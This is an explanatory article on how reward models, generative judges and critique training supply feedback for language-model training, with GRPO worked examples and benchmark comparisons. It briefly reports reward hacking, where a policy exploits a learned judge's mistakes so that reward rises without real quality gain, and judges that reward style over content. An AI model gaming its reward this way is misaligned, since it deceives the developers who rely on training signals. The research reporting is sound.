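# Reward models and generative critics as feedback for training language models, compared with training a model to critique

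## How a language model learns from feedback

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but its answers to questions may be wrong or unhelpful. Much of the later training relies on feedback. The model produces an answer, something evaluates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rated answers more likely.

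The evaluator is often a learned model too. A reward model returns a score, either alone or at the end of a written assessment. A generative critic writes a critique, which describes the errors in an answer and may suggest a correction. An alternative is to train the answering model to write critiques itself. Researchers disagree about which of these approaches teaches a model the most.

### The policy and two ways to train it

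The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Adding that token to the state produces the new state. The policy therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

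Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the policy writes "340 + 58 = 398". The method is right, since 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 remains to be added. But 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so the answer should be 408.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the policy a correct worked answer, such as "340 + 68 = 408", and raises the probability of every token in it, without using the policy's own mistaken answer. Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to what the policy wrote, such as "340 + 58 = 398", where 58 should be 68, and makes that answer more or less likely depending on the reward. This doesn't require a correct worked answer, but a person or system has to supply the reward.

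*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update changes the log-probability of the tokens in some text, and a coefficient sets the direction and strength of the change. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the text comes from the current version of the model and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative. An intermediate method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with a coefficient of 1.

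The DeepSeek researchers compared these methods on a mathematics model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sampling from the current policy beat sampling from a frozen starting model, mainly late in training, when the two models differed more. Reinforcement learning that also penalised wrong answers did even better. On a larger model, it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. It improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The researchers inferred that training had mostly made correct answers more frequent on problems where the model could already find them. If so, a policy that never reaches 408 has little to gain from a reward, because the reward works on what the policy already produces.

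### Where the reward comes from

One source of feedback is human preference. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. People cannot rate every answer the language model produces during reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained a scalar reward model to predict the rankings and used it to score the answers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

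For some tasks, a rule can replace people. A program compares the final number with 408, or runs code against its tests, and returns 1 or 0, which is called a verifiable reward. This costs less than human ratings and is consistent, but it covers only what the rule checks. The answer "340 + 58 = 408" would get a 1 despite containing two errors that cancel. Verifiable rewards have still led to large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, code and logic with rules that checked the answer and its format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%.

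When no rule can check an answer, as with an essay or medical advice, a learned judge has to evaluate it. The judge may be scalar or generative, and its training labels may come from people, a rule or another model. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests when it built the full DeepSeek-R1. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons labelled by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised.

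A learned judge can score tasks that a fixed rule cannot, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The company did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which the training reward rises without a matching rise in real quality. Even for general requests, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

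### Turning rewards into updates: GRPO

A reward of 1 means one thing if the policy nearly always succeeds and another if it nearly always fails, so the algorithm needs a point of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, compares answers to the same question with each other. It samples a group of answers, obtains a reward for each, and computes an advantage:

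advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 four times and gets 408 only once, with "340 + 58 = 398" among the wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation would give +1.5 and −0.5.) The update then raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. GRPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, and it adds a penalty, called the KL penalty, for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

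In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the correct "340" using the same coefficient as for the incorrect "58". *DeepSeekMath* also tested separate rewards for each reasoning step, which worked better in its experiments but required a model that could score steps.

If all four answers fail, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case, and a short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that the reward then contributes no gradient. Only the KL penalty can still change the policy. The same happens when all four answers are correct.

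Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the update for a question depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in its group. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradient directions of the correct and incorrect answers. For a group of four, the standard deviation is 0.5 when two answers are correct, 0.43 when one is, and 0 when none is. A group gives no signal when its answers are all correct or all incorrect. If the policy succeeds with probability p and the group has G answers, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

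The chance that a group of answers gives no signal can be very high. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters that solved only 0.08% of grade-school problems under one prompt, so a group of eight answers was entirely wrong with probability 0.994. Another prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then gave a signal. Bay and Yearick also applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. There, 59% of groups would give no signal at size four and 44% at size eight. About 11% of the problems would give none at any size, because the model had solved them either every time or never in 64 attempts.

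One remedy, described in *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling and discard questions on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This avoids wasted updates, but it also drops the hardest questions. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. A group of wrong answers then produces an update, which shows that the earlier lack of an update was due to how GRPO compares answers, not to reinforcement learning in general. However, an update that makes four wrong products less likely still does not contain the information that 17 × 4 is 68.

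### Two meanings of "critic"

In reinforcement learning, a critic is traditionally a value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect from the current state. The policy is called the "actor". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two work together in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. The language model writes an answer, a reward model or rule scores it, and the value function predicts the score. The update depends on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Given the unfinished answer "340 + 58", a good value function would predict a reward near zero, but it would not explain why.

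A value function also differs from a reward model in that it needs retraining as the policy changes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas the value function estimates at each token how well the current policy is likely to do. Training a value function alongside the policy takes a lot of compute and memory. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) count four models that PPO holds in memory at once: the policy, reference, reward and value models. GRPO removes the value model and uses the group mean instead.

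The newer meaning of "critic" is a language model that writes critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such models at OpenAI to point out problems in code. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a model to write critiques. They found that PPO's value network, a critic in the older sense, gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was, so they switched to GRPO, which has no value network. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) combines the two roles. Its critic predicts future outcomes, as a value function does, but expresses the evaluation in text and gives reasons. Outside such hybrids, it is clearer to call the network that predicts reward a "value function" and keep "critic" for the model that writes critiques.

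### Four uses of one wrong answer

What, then, should an evaluator do with "340 + 58 = 398"? Researchers have developed four positions.

- Return a score. A scalar reward model reads the question and the answer and outputs 0. GRPO converts the 0 into an advantage, and the answer becomes less likely.
- Reason, then score. A generative reward model writes that 17 × 20 is indeed 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and not 58, and that the total is therefore wrong. It ends with a score of 0. In the simplest arrangement the policy's update uses only that 0, and the reasoning is there to make it more reliable.
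- Write a critique that leads to a revised answer. The critic points out that 17 × 4 is 68 and asks for a new sum. The policy reads this and writes a refinement, "340 + 68 = 408", which can itself become training material.
- Train the policy to write the critique. The policy receives the question together with the wrong answer and learns to find the error, either by imitating existing critiques (critique fine-tuning) or by earning a reward when its verdict is correct. The hope is that a model with practice at finding such errors will make fewer of them.

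Xie and colleagues train their model to write critiques that contain an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a final judgment of "correct" or "incorrect". The judgment can act as a score, while the suggestions can guide a revision. A comparison between the positions therefore has to separate what the evaluator writes from what the training procedure uses.

### Is judging easier than answering?

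Using a model as the evaluator is most attractive if judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is plausible because some wrong answers can be rejected with a quick check. If a model answers that 17 × 24 is 398, for example, a judge can reject the answer without multiplying, because every multiple of 24 is divisible by 4 and 398 is not. But such checks are incomplete. A check of the last digit, which must be 8 because 7 × 4 is 28, would miss the error. The divisibility check catches it but doesn't show where the mistake is. To write a useful critique, the critic has to work out 17 × 4 itself, which is most of the calculation needed to answer the question.

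So the advantage of judging over answering is an assumption that needs testing separately for verdicts and for critiques. Early evidence is mixed. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve mathematics problems and found that the models' ability to check their own solutions did not improve correspondingly. When the models judged another model's solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2% after this training, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%.

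Critiques that a model writes without outside help can also be weak. Xie and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter coding model criticise and revise its own programs, and its success rate on contest problems rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. It reached 11.76% when the model could use test results while writing its critiques. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained specifically for the job did much better. They caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and for code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported some bugs that did not exist.

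## The case for a learned score

The simplest of the four positions is to train the policy only on the score from a scalar reward model. The argument for this is that algorithms like GRPO need a number anyway, and a model that generates no text can produce one quickly. Developers can then focus on making the number accurate.

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the model's last internal state into a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for these models.

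### Learning a score from comparisons

Nobody can look up the true score of an essay, but people can say which of two essays they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and long used to rank sports teams, turns such choices into scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what it assumes about human labels. Every answer has a fixed underlying quality r. Each annotator perceives that quality with a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, then a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

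P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The strength of the correction is 1 minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore influence training the most, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide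 gap have almost no influence.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. For this reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifts its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations average 0. The basic loss also ignores how strongly an annotator preferred one answer. A variant in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) subtracts a margin from the gap. With a margin of 1, the pair above has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

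Reward models have far less data per item than sports or chatbot rankings do. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot ranking with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In a reward model's training data, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the true reward is a smooth enough function of the answer's features. The proof doesn't guarantee that a model trained on limited data will score answers on content rather than style.

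### What the optimiser needs

During policy training, InstructGPT's reward combined the reward model's score with a KL penalty, measured against the supervised starting model:

reward = r(prompt, answer) − β ln(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

The two π terms are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

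GRPO uses learned scores the same way it uses a verifiable reward. If four answers score 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1, their advantages are +1.44, +0.24, −0.36 and −1.32. These advantages give a training signal even if all four answers are wrong, whereas a right-or-wrong rule would give none. The signal is useful if the scores reflect which wrong answers are closer to being right. But if the scores of four equally good answers differ by a few hundredths of a point, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and turns that noise into advantages of normal size.

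Sun and colleagues argue that scores only need to put answers in the right order. This is clearly enough for picking the best of several answers, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which one scores highest. GRPO needs somewhat more, because its updates also depend on the gaps between scores. In the example above, raising the top score from 1.2 to 5.2 keeps the order but changes the second answer's advantage from +0.24 to −0.32, so the update now makes that answer less likely. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for the right order and for gaps between scores that reflect differences in quality.

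A scalar model is trained to produce such gaps, which gives it an advantage over some generative judges. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge on the same preference data, both from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative judge was much better at picking the preferred answer, but most of its lead disappeared when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward. They attribute this to the conversion, because the probability of a verdict is often a poor measure of quality after a judge has reasoned its way to it. When they computed rewards from rankings instead, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. The scalar model's advantage here is therefore convenience, and a better conversion can reduce it.

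*Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on video, identifies a related problem in judges that write their score as a token. Standard training treats the possible scores as unrelated categories, so when the right score is 5, it penalizes a 4 about as much as a 1. The Bradley-Terry loss instead moves a continuous score up or down.

InstructGPT was an early demonstration that a learned reward works for general requests. Its reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. When tested on contractors whose rankings it had not seen, a model of this kind predicted their preferences 69.6% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with each other. The contractors preferred answers from the trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 85% of the time.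 Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of these gains, and training against the reward model added more.

### One pass for each answer

A scalar model scores an answer in one forward pass, or one run of the network. When InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine answers, they produced 36 comparisons, but the reward model had to process only the nine answers. A scalar model saves more compute during policy training. For 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, it makes 8,000 passes, while a judge that writes 500 tokens about each answer writes 4 million tokens.

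Writing a judgment is also slower than reading an answer, because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to write a judgment one token at a time. A 500-token judgment therefore takes about 500 successive steps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, say that written reasoning takes orders of magnitude more computation than a scalar score. That is fair for the number of successive steps, but the difference in total arithmetic is smaller because the scalar model also has to process every token of the answer.

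### Scoring the result or the steps

An outcome reward model learns from labels on final results, and a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. A solution to 17 × 24 might have three lines, "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 58" and "340 + 58 = 398". The outcome label is "wrong", and the step labels are "correct" for the first line and "wrong" from the second line on. If the last line were "340 + 58 = 408", the outcome label would be "correct", but the step labels would still show the error.

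Step labels make it easier to work out which part of an answer should get the reward. Pan and colleagues explain that an outcome reward gives 0 to every token before the last, while a process reward model gives a reward at the end of each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, compared outcome and process reward models on grade-school math problems. After each step of a solution, the outcome model estimated the chance of reaching the right final answer, while the process model estimated the chance that all steps so far were correct. A program could produce the outcome model's labels by checking the final answer. The process model's labels came from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

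The researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and compared ways of choosing among them. A majority vote gave the wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems. Choosing by the outcome model's scores reduced this to 14.8%, and choosing by the process model's scores reduced it to 14.1%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a faulty step fell from 11.4% with the majority vote to 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model. The uncertainty ranges for the last two figures overlap almost completely, so the step labels brought little measurable benefit here.

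One reason is that the outcome model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. This favours a learned score over a bare rule, because the model can generalise from many final answers to what sound reasoning looks like. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a much larger collection of step labels for harder mathematics problems.

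### Where scalar models stand

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. A separate section tests for the noise problem described above, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good judge should score all the correct answers about equally and above the wrong ones.

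In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model of the same name, with 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs using the plain Bradley-Terry loss. It led their results with 84.1%, followed by a 72-billion-parameter generative judge with 82.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. An experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with additional data reached 86.5%.

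By June 2026 the best scalar and generative judges had similar scores. *Skill-RM* (2026) introduced a generative judge that consults scoring guidelines and runs checks before it decides. The table compares it with scalar models and with the same language model prompted to judge directly. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can ignore style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

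| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | Generative, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | Generative, with tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The scalar model comes within a point of Skill-RM on RewardBench 2 with less than a third of the parameters and a single pass. Scalar models were also among the top performers on long answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026). However, the closed models in the Skill-RM comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results don't show how scalar models compare with the strongest language models of late 2026.

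Scalar models are weakest where judging takes several steps of reasoning. On JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter scalar model with OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model at its highest setting. The scalar model won on knowledge questions, 76.6% to 67.5%, and narrowly on mathematics. It lost on reasoning, 75.5% to 89.8%, and on code, 78.6% to 100%.

More training data can partly make up for a scalar reward model's lack of reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples to reason before judging, and it averaged 84.2% across the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Skywork's scalar model, built on a Qwen3 model of the same size and trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 83.2%. The scalar approach therefore needs far more labels, but it avoids the extra computation that a reasoning judge uses on every answer it evaluates.

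### What a score leaves out

Researchers who train scalar reward models acknowledge that it is hard to know what the scores are based on. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) notes that one can't easily tell whether a model has learned people's actual preferences or superficial features that happen to accompany them, such as length. The training data are part of the problem, because a preference label records which answer won but not why (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026).

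RM-Bench shows how large the effect can be. The better answer has the more appealing style in its easy pairs, and the worse answer has it in the hard pairs. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly in 88.9% of easy pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than chance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports almost the same scores, 87.6% and 42.4%, for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same preference data. This suggests that the bias came from the data and a larger model would not have removed it.

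Better data has helped a great deal. Two generations of Skywork models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The older one, trained on about 80,000 pairs, got 49.3% of the hard pairs right, while the newer one, trained on 26 million, got 86.5%. But a Qwen3 model of equal size trained on the same new data got only 70.1%, so the starting model matters too.

Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial model, so quantity alone does not explain these gains. In a smaller experiment, filtering the data with language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, and annotators with detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. Careful human labelling therefore remains the main expense, although language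 models can label more data by imitating verified examples.

Ye and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by giving the scalar model a written critique along with each answer. One good critique was worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But another model then has to write a critique for every answer the reward model scores, which removes most of the speed advantage.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's quirks have less effect. Ensembles are common, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one among its standard baselines. An ensemble of five scalar models needs only five passes, which can run in parallel. Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes, but models trained on the same data may all give higher scores to the same style.

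Even with these remedies, a score doesn't show how to repair an answer. A process reward model comes closest because it can identify "17 × 4 = 58" as the first wrong step, but the policy still has to find 68 by sampling.

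## The case for a judge that reasons before it scores

Suppose an answer calculates 17 × 24 as "340 + 58 = 398". A scalar reward model has to score it in a single pass. A person would probably work out 17 × 4 first, and a generative reward model can do the same because it writes an assessment before its verdict, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. The argument for this approach is that writing out the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate, especially when judging an answer takes several steps.

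### From an assessment to a reward

The judge's prompt contains the question, one or more answers, and instructions on what to look for. Suppose the question is a multiplication problem, answer A is "340 + 58 = 398" and answer B is "340 + 68 = 408". The judge works through the multiplication, finds the error in A, and ends with its verdict, "B", in a format that a program can extract. The program ignores the rest of the text and converts the verdict into a number used to update the policy.

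Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, define this formally for two answers. The judge, with parameters θ, writes a judgment j of T tokens with probability

P_θ(j | x, A, B) = ∏ P_θ(j_t | x, A, B, j_1, …, j_(t−1)), for t = 1 to T

where x is the question. The verdict is part of j, so its probability depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Training tries to make the verdict match the human preference label as often as possible.

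### One answer or two

A judge can score one answer, as in "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", or compare two, as in "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Both examples come from *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards. Comparing is often easier because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 3 means. But GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group, and a comparison doesn't provide one directly.

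*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that compares answers in pairs and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but it picks a winner without rating the other answers. When the judge chose the best of eight solutions to MATH problems, its choice was correct 90.3% of the time with Elo ratings and 90.0% with a knockout.

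*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's comparisons between answers directly instead of ratings. GRPO uses the difference between an answer's reward and the group mean, which equals the average of the answer's differences from every answer in the group, including itself. The judge can estimate these differences by expressing the strength of each preference on a scale of 1 to 3. If it prefers an answer to the three others in its group by 2, 1 and 3, that answer is (0 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 above the mean. GRPO can then scale these differences from the mean as usual.

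Scoring answers separately avoids the extra comparisons, but the scores are coarse. If a judge gives all four answers in a group an 8 out of 10, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A finer reward comes from the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible score before it chose one:

reward = Σ s × P(s), for s = 1 to 10

Suppose a judge assigns the scores 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one answer, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected scores are 8.2 and 7.8. Using the expected score requires no extra run of the model, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. It helps less when the written assessment has already determined the score, because nearly all the probability then falls on one number.

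An option that takes more compute is to sample several assessments and add up their scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10. Eight assessments give a total between 8 and 80, so there are 73 possible rewards instead of 10. The assessments can also cover different aspects of an answer. A scalar model gains nothing from repeated sampling because it returns the same score every time.

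### The first judges that wrote critiques

In 2024, several groups added critiques to scalar reward models while keeping the scalar output. Ye and colleagues had other language models write the critiques. The results depended heavily on which model wrote them, and poor critiques could be worse than none. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly on 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs without critiques. Its accuracy rose to 69.9% with critiques from Command R+, a much larger model, but fell to 43.1% with critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model.

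Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained a reward model to write its own critique of an answer and then predict a scalar score from both the answer and the critique. Compared with ordinary scalar models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter model.

These methods needed critiques from a stronger model, which a developer working on the strongest model doesn't have. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, a Meta paper that first appeared in 2024. In their system, Critic-RM, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model first writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They keep a preference pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score.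 The same model then ranks the remaining critiques or summarises them into better ones.

Critic-RM learns to write critiques and to predict rewards, but the two tasks need different amounts of training. Seeing many critiques helps the model write them, while repeated training on the preference labels makes it overfit. The researchers therefore combine the two losses with a changing weight λ:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × reward loss

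In the first of two passes through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass λ falls steadily to 0.1. Reversing the order made the results worse.

Yu and colleagues report gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted language models. The largest of these gains are over a prompted Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a scalar model trained on the same preference pairs scored 86.4%, while their method scored between 89.6% and 90.5%, a gain of 3.2 to 4.1 points. Their reimplementation of Critique-out-Loud, also trained on the same pairs, scored 87.6%, which suggests that filtering the critiques mattered as much as generating them.

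It is less clear how much the final score in such hybrids depends on the critique. When Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built their own version of Critique-out-Loud and averaged its scores over eight critiques, its overall benchmark score rose only from 68.5 to 68.8. The critiques varied widely between samples, but the scalar scores hardly changed.

### Reinforcement learning for the judge

The judges of 2025 dropped the scalar output and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with the judge itself as the policy. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair of responses, and each assessment receives a reward if its verdict matches the preference label. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that preceded the correct verdicts. This training requires no example critiques, so any collection of preference labels can serve as training data.

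RM-R1 is trained in two stages. In the first, distillation, the judge learns to reproduce about 8,700 explanations of why one answer was better than another, written by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second stage is GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. RM-R1 begins each judgment by classifying the question. If the question involves mathematics, code or other reasoning, the judge solves it first and compares the answers with its own solution. For other requests, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria and applies it to the answers.

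Chen and colleagues tested how much each component of RM-R1 adds, starting with a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised it to 90.1%, then sorting the questions by type raised it to 90.8%, and distillation raised it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Averaged over three benchmarks, the best RM-R1 model scored 81.5%, compared with 78.8% for the strongest scalar model in the comparison, which had more than twice as many parameters.

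*Reward Reasoning Model* omits the distillation stage. Its judges start from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and learn from about 420,000 preference pairs with the same reward of +1 or −1. The paper compares this approach with a judge trained from the same model on the same data to give its verdict immediately. At 32 billion parameters, the judge that reasoned scored higher on RewardBench's reasoning section (98.3% to 90.9%) but lower on difficult chat questions (81.1% to 85.1%). Its overall score was only 0.8 points higher.

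*Reward Reasoning Model* also used its judge to train a policy. The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection gathered from the web, and neither the policy nor the judge received reference answers, which verifiable rewards would have required. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each question. Each answer faced four randomly chosen opponents, the judge decided the 32 matches, and the resulting Elo ratings became the rewards for GRPO. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether a scalar reward model would have worked as well.

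Think-RM tests whether a judge should reason at greater length than earlier judges, which wrote a few hundred tokens at most. Hong and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write ten assessments of each pair of responses, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the longest one with a correct verdict. They then trained the Llama model using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the version that also predicts how strong the preference is, a verdict that picks the right response but gets the strength wrong gets a reward of 0.5.

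On RM-Bench, Think-RM scored 75.1%. A judge trained on short explanations written by people scored 67.8%, and a majority vote over 16 of its judgments raised this only to 68.1%. One long assessment was more accurate than many short ones combined, at a similar total length. The reinforcement learning stage hardly changed Think-RM's accuracy on this benchmark, but it cut the average assessment from 3,229 tokens to 1,799.

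These gains did not fully carry over when Hong and colleagues trained policies. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, a policy trained with Think-RM won 31.6% of comparisons, compared with 27.5% for one trained with a scalar model. But policies trained with the judges that gave short explanations did just as well, at 31.7% and 31.9%. The researchers suggest that the training prompts were too easy for long reasoning to matter.

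DeepSeek-GRM is designed for general requests, where the criteria vary from one question to the next. It first writes principles for judging the answers to a question, then a critique based on them, and finally a score for each answer. During GRPO, it receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its overall score across four benchmark results fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

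Sampling helped DeepSeek-GRM more than it helped the hybrid judges. With 32 assessments per question, its score rose to 71.0. It reached 72.8 when a separate scalar model, trained to identify assessments with correct verdicts, discarded the worse half of them. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge, voting over 32 assessments, roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once.

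The table compares each system with a model that learned from the same preference data but gives its score or verdict without writing anything first.

| Judge | Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-RM, 70B | RewardBench | 86.4 | 90.5 |
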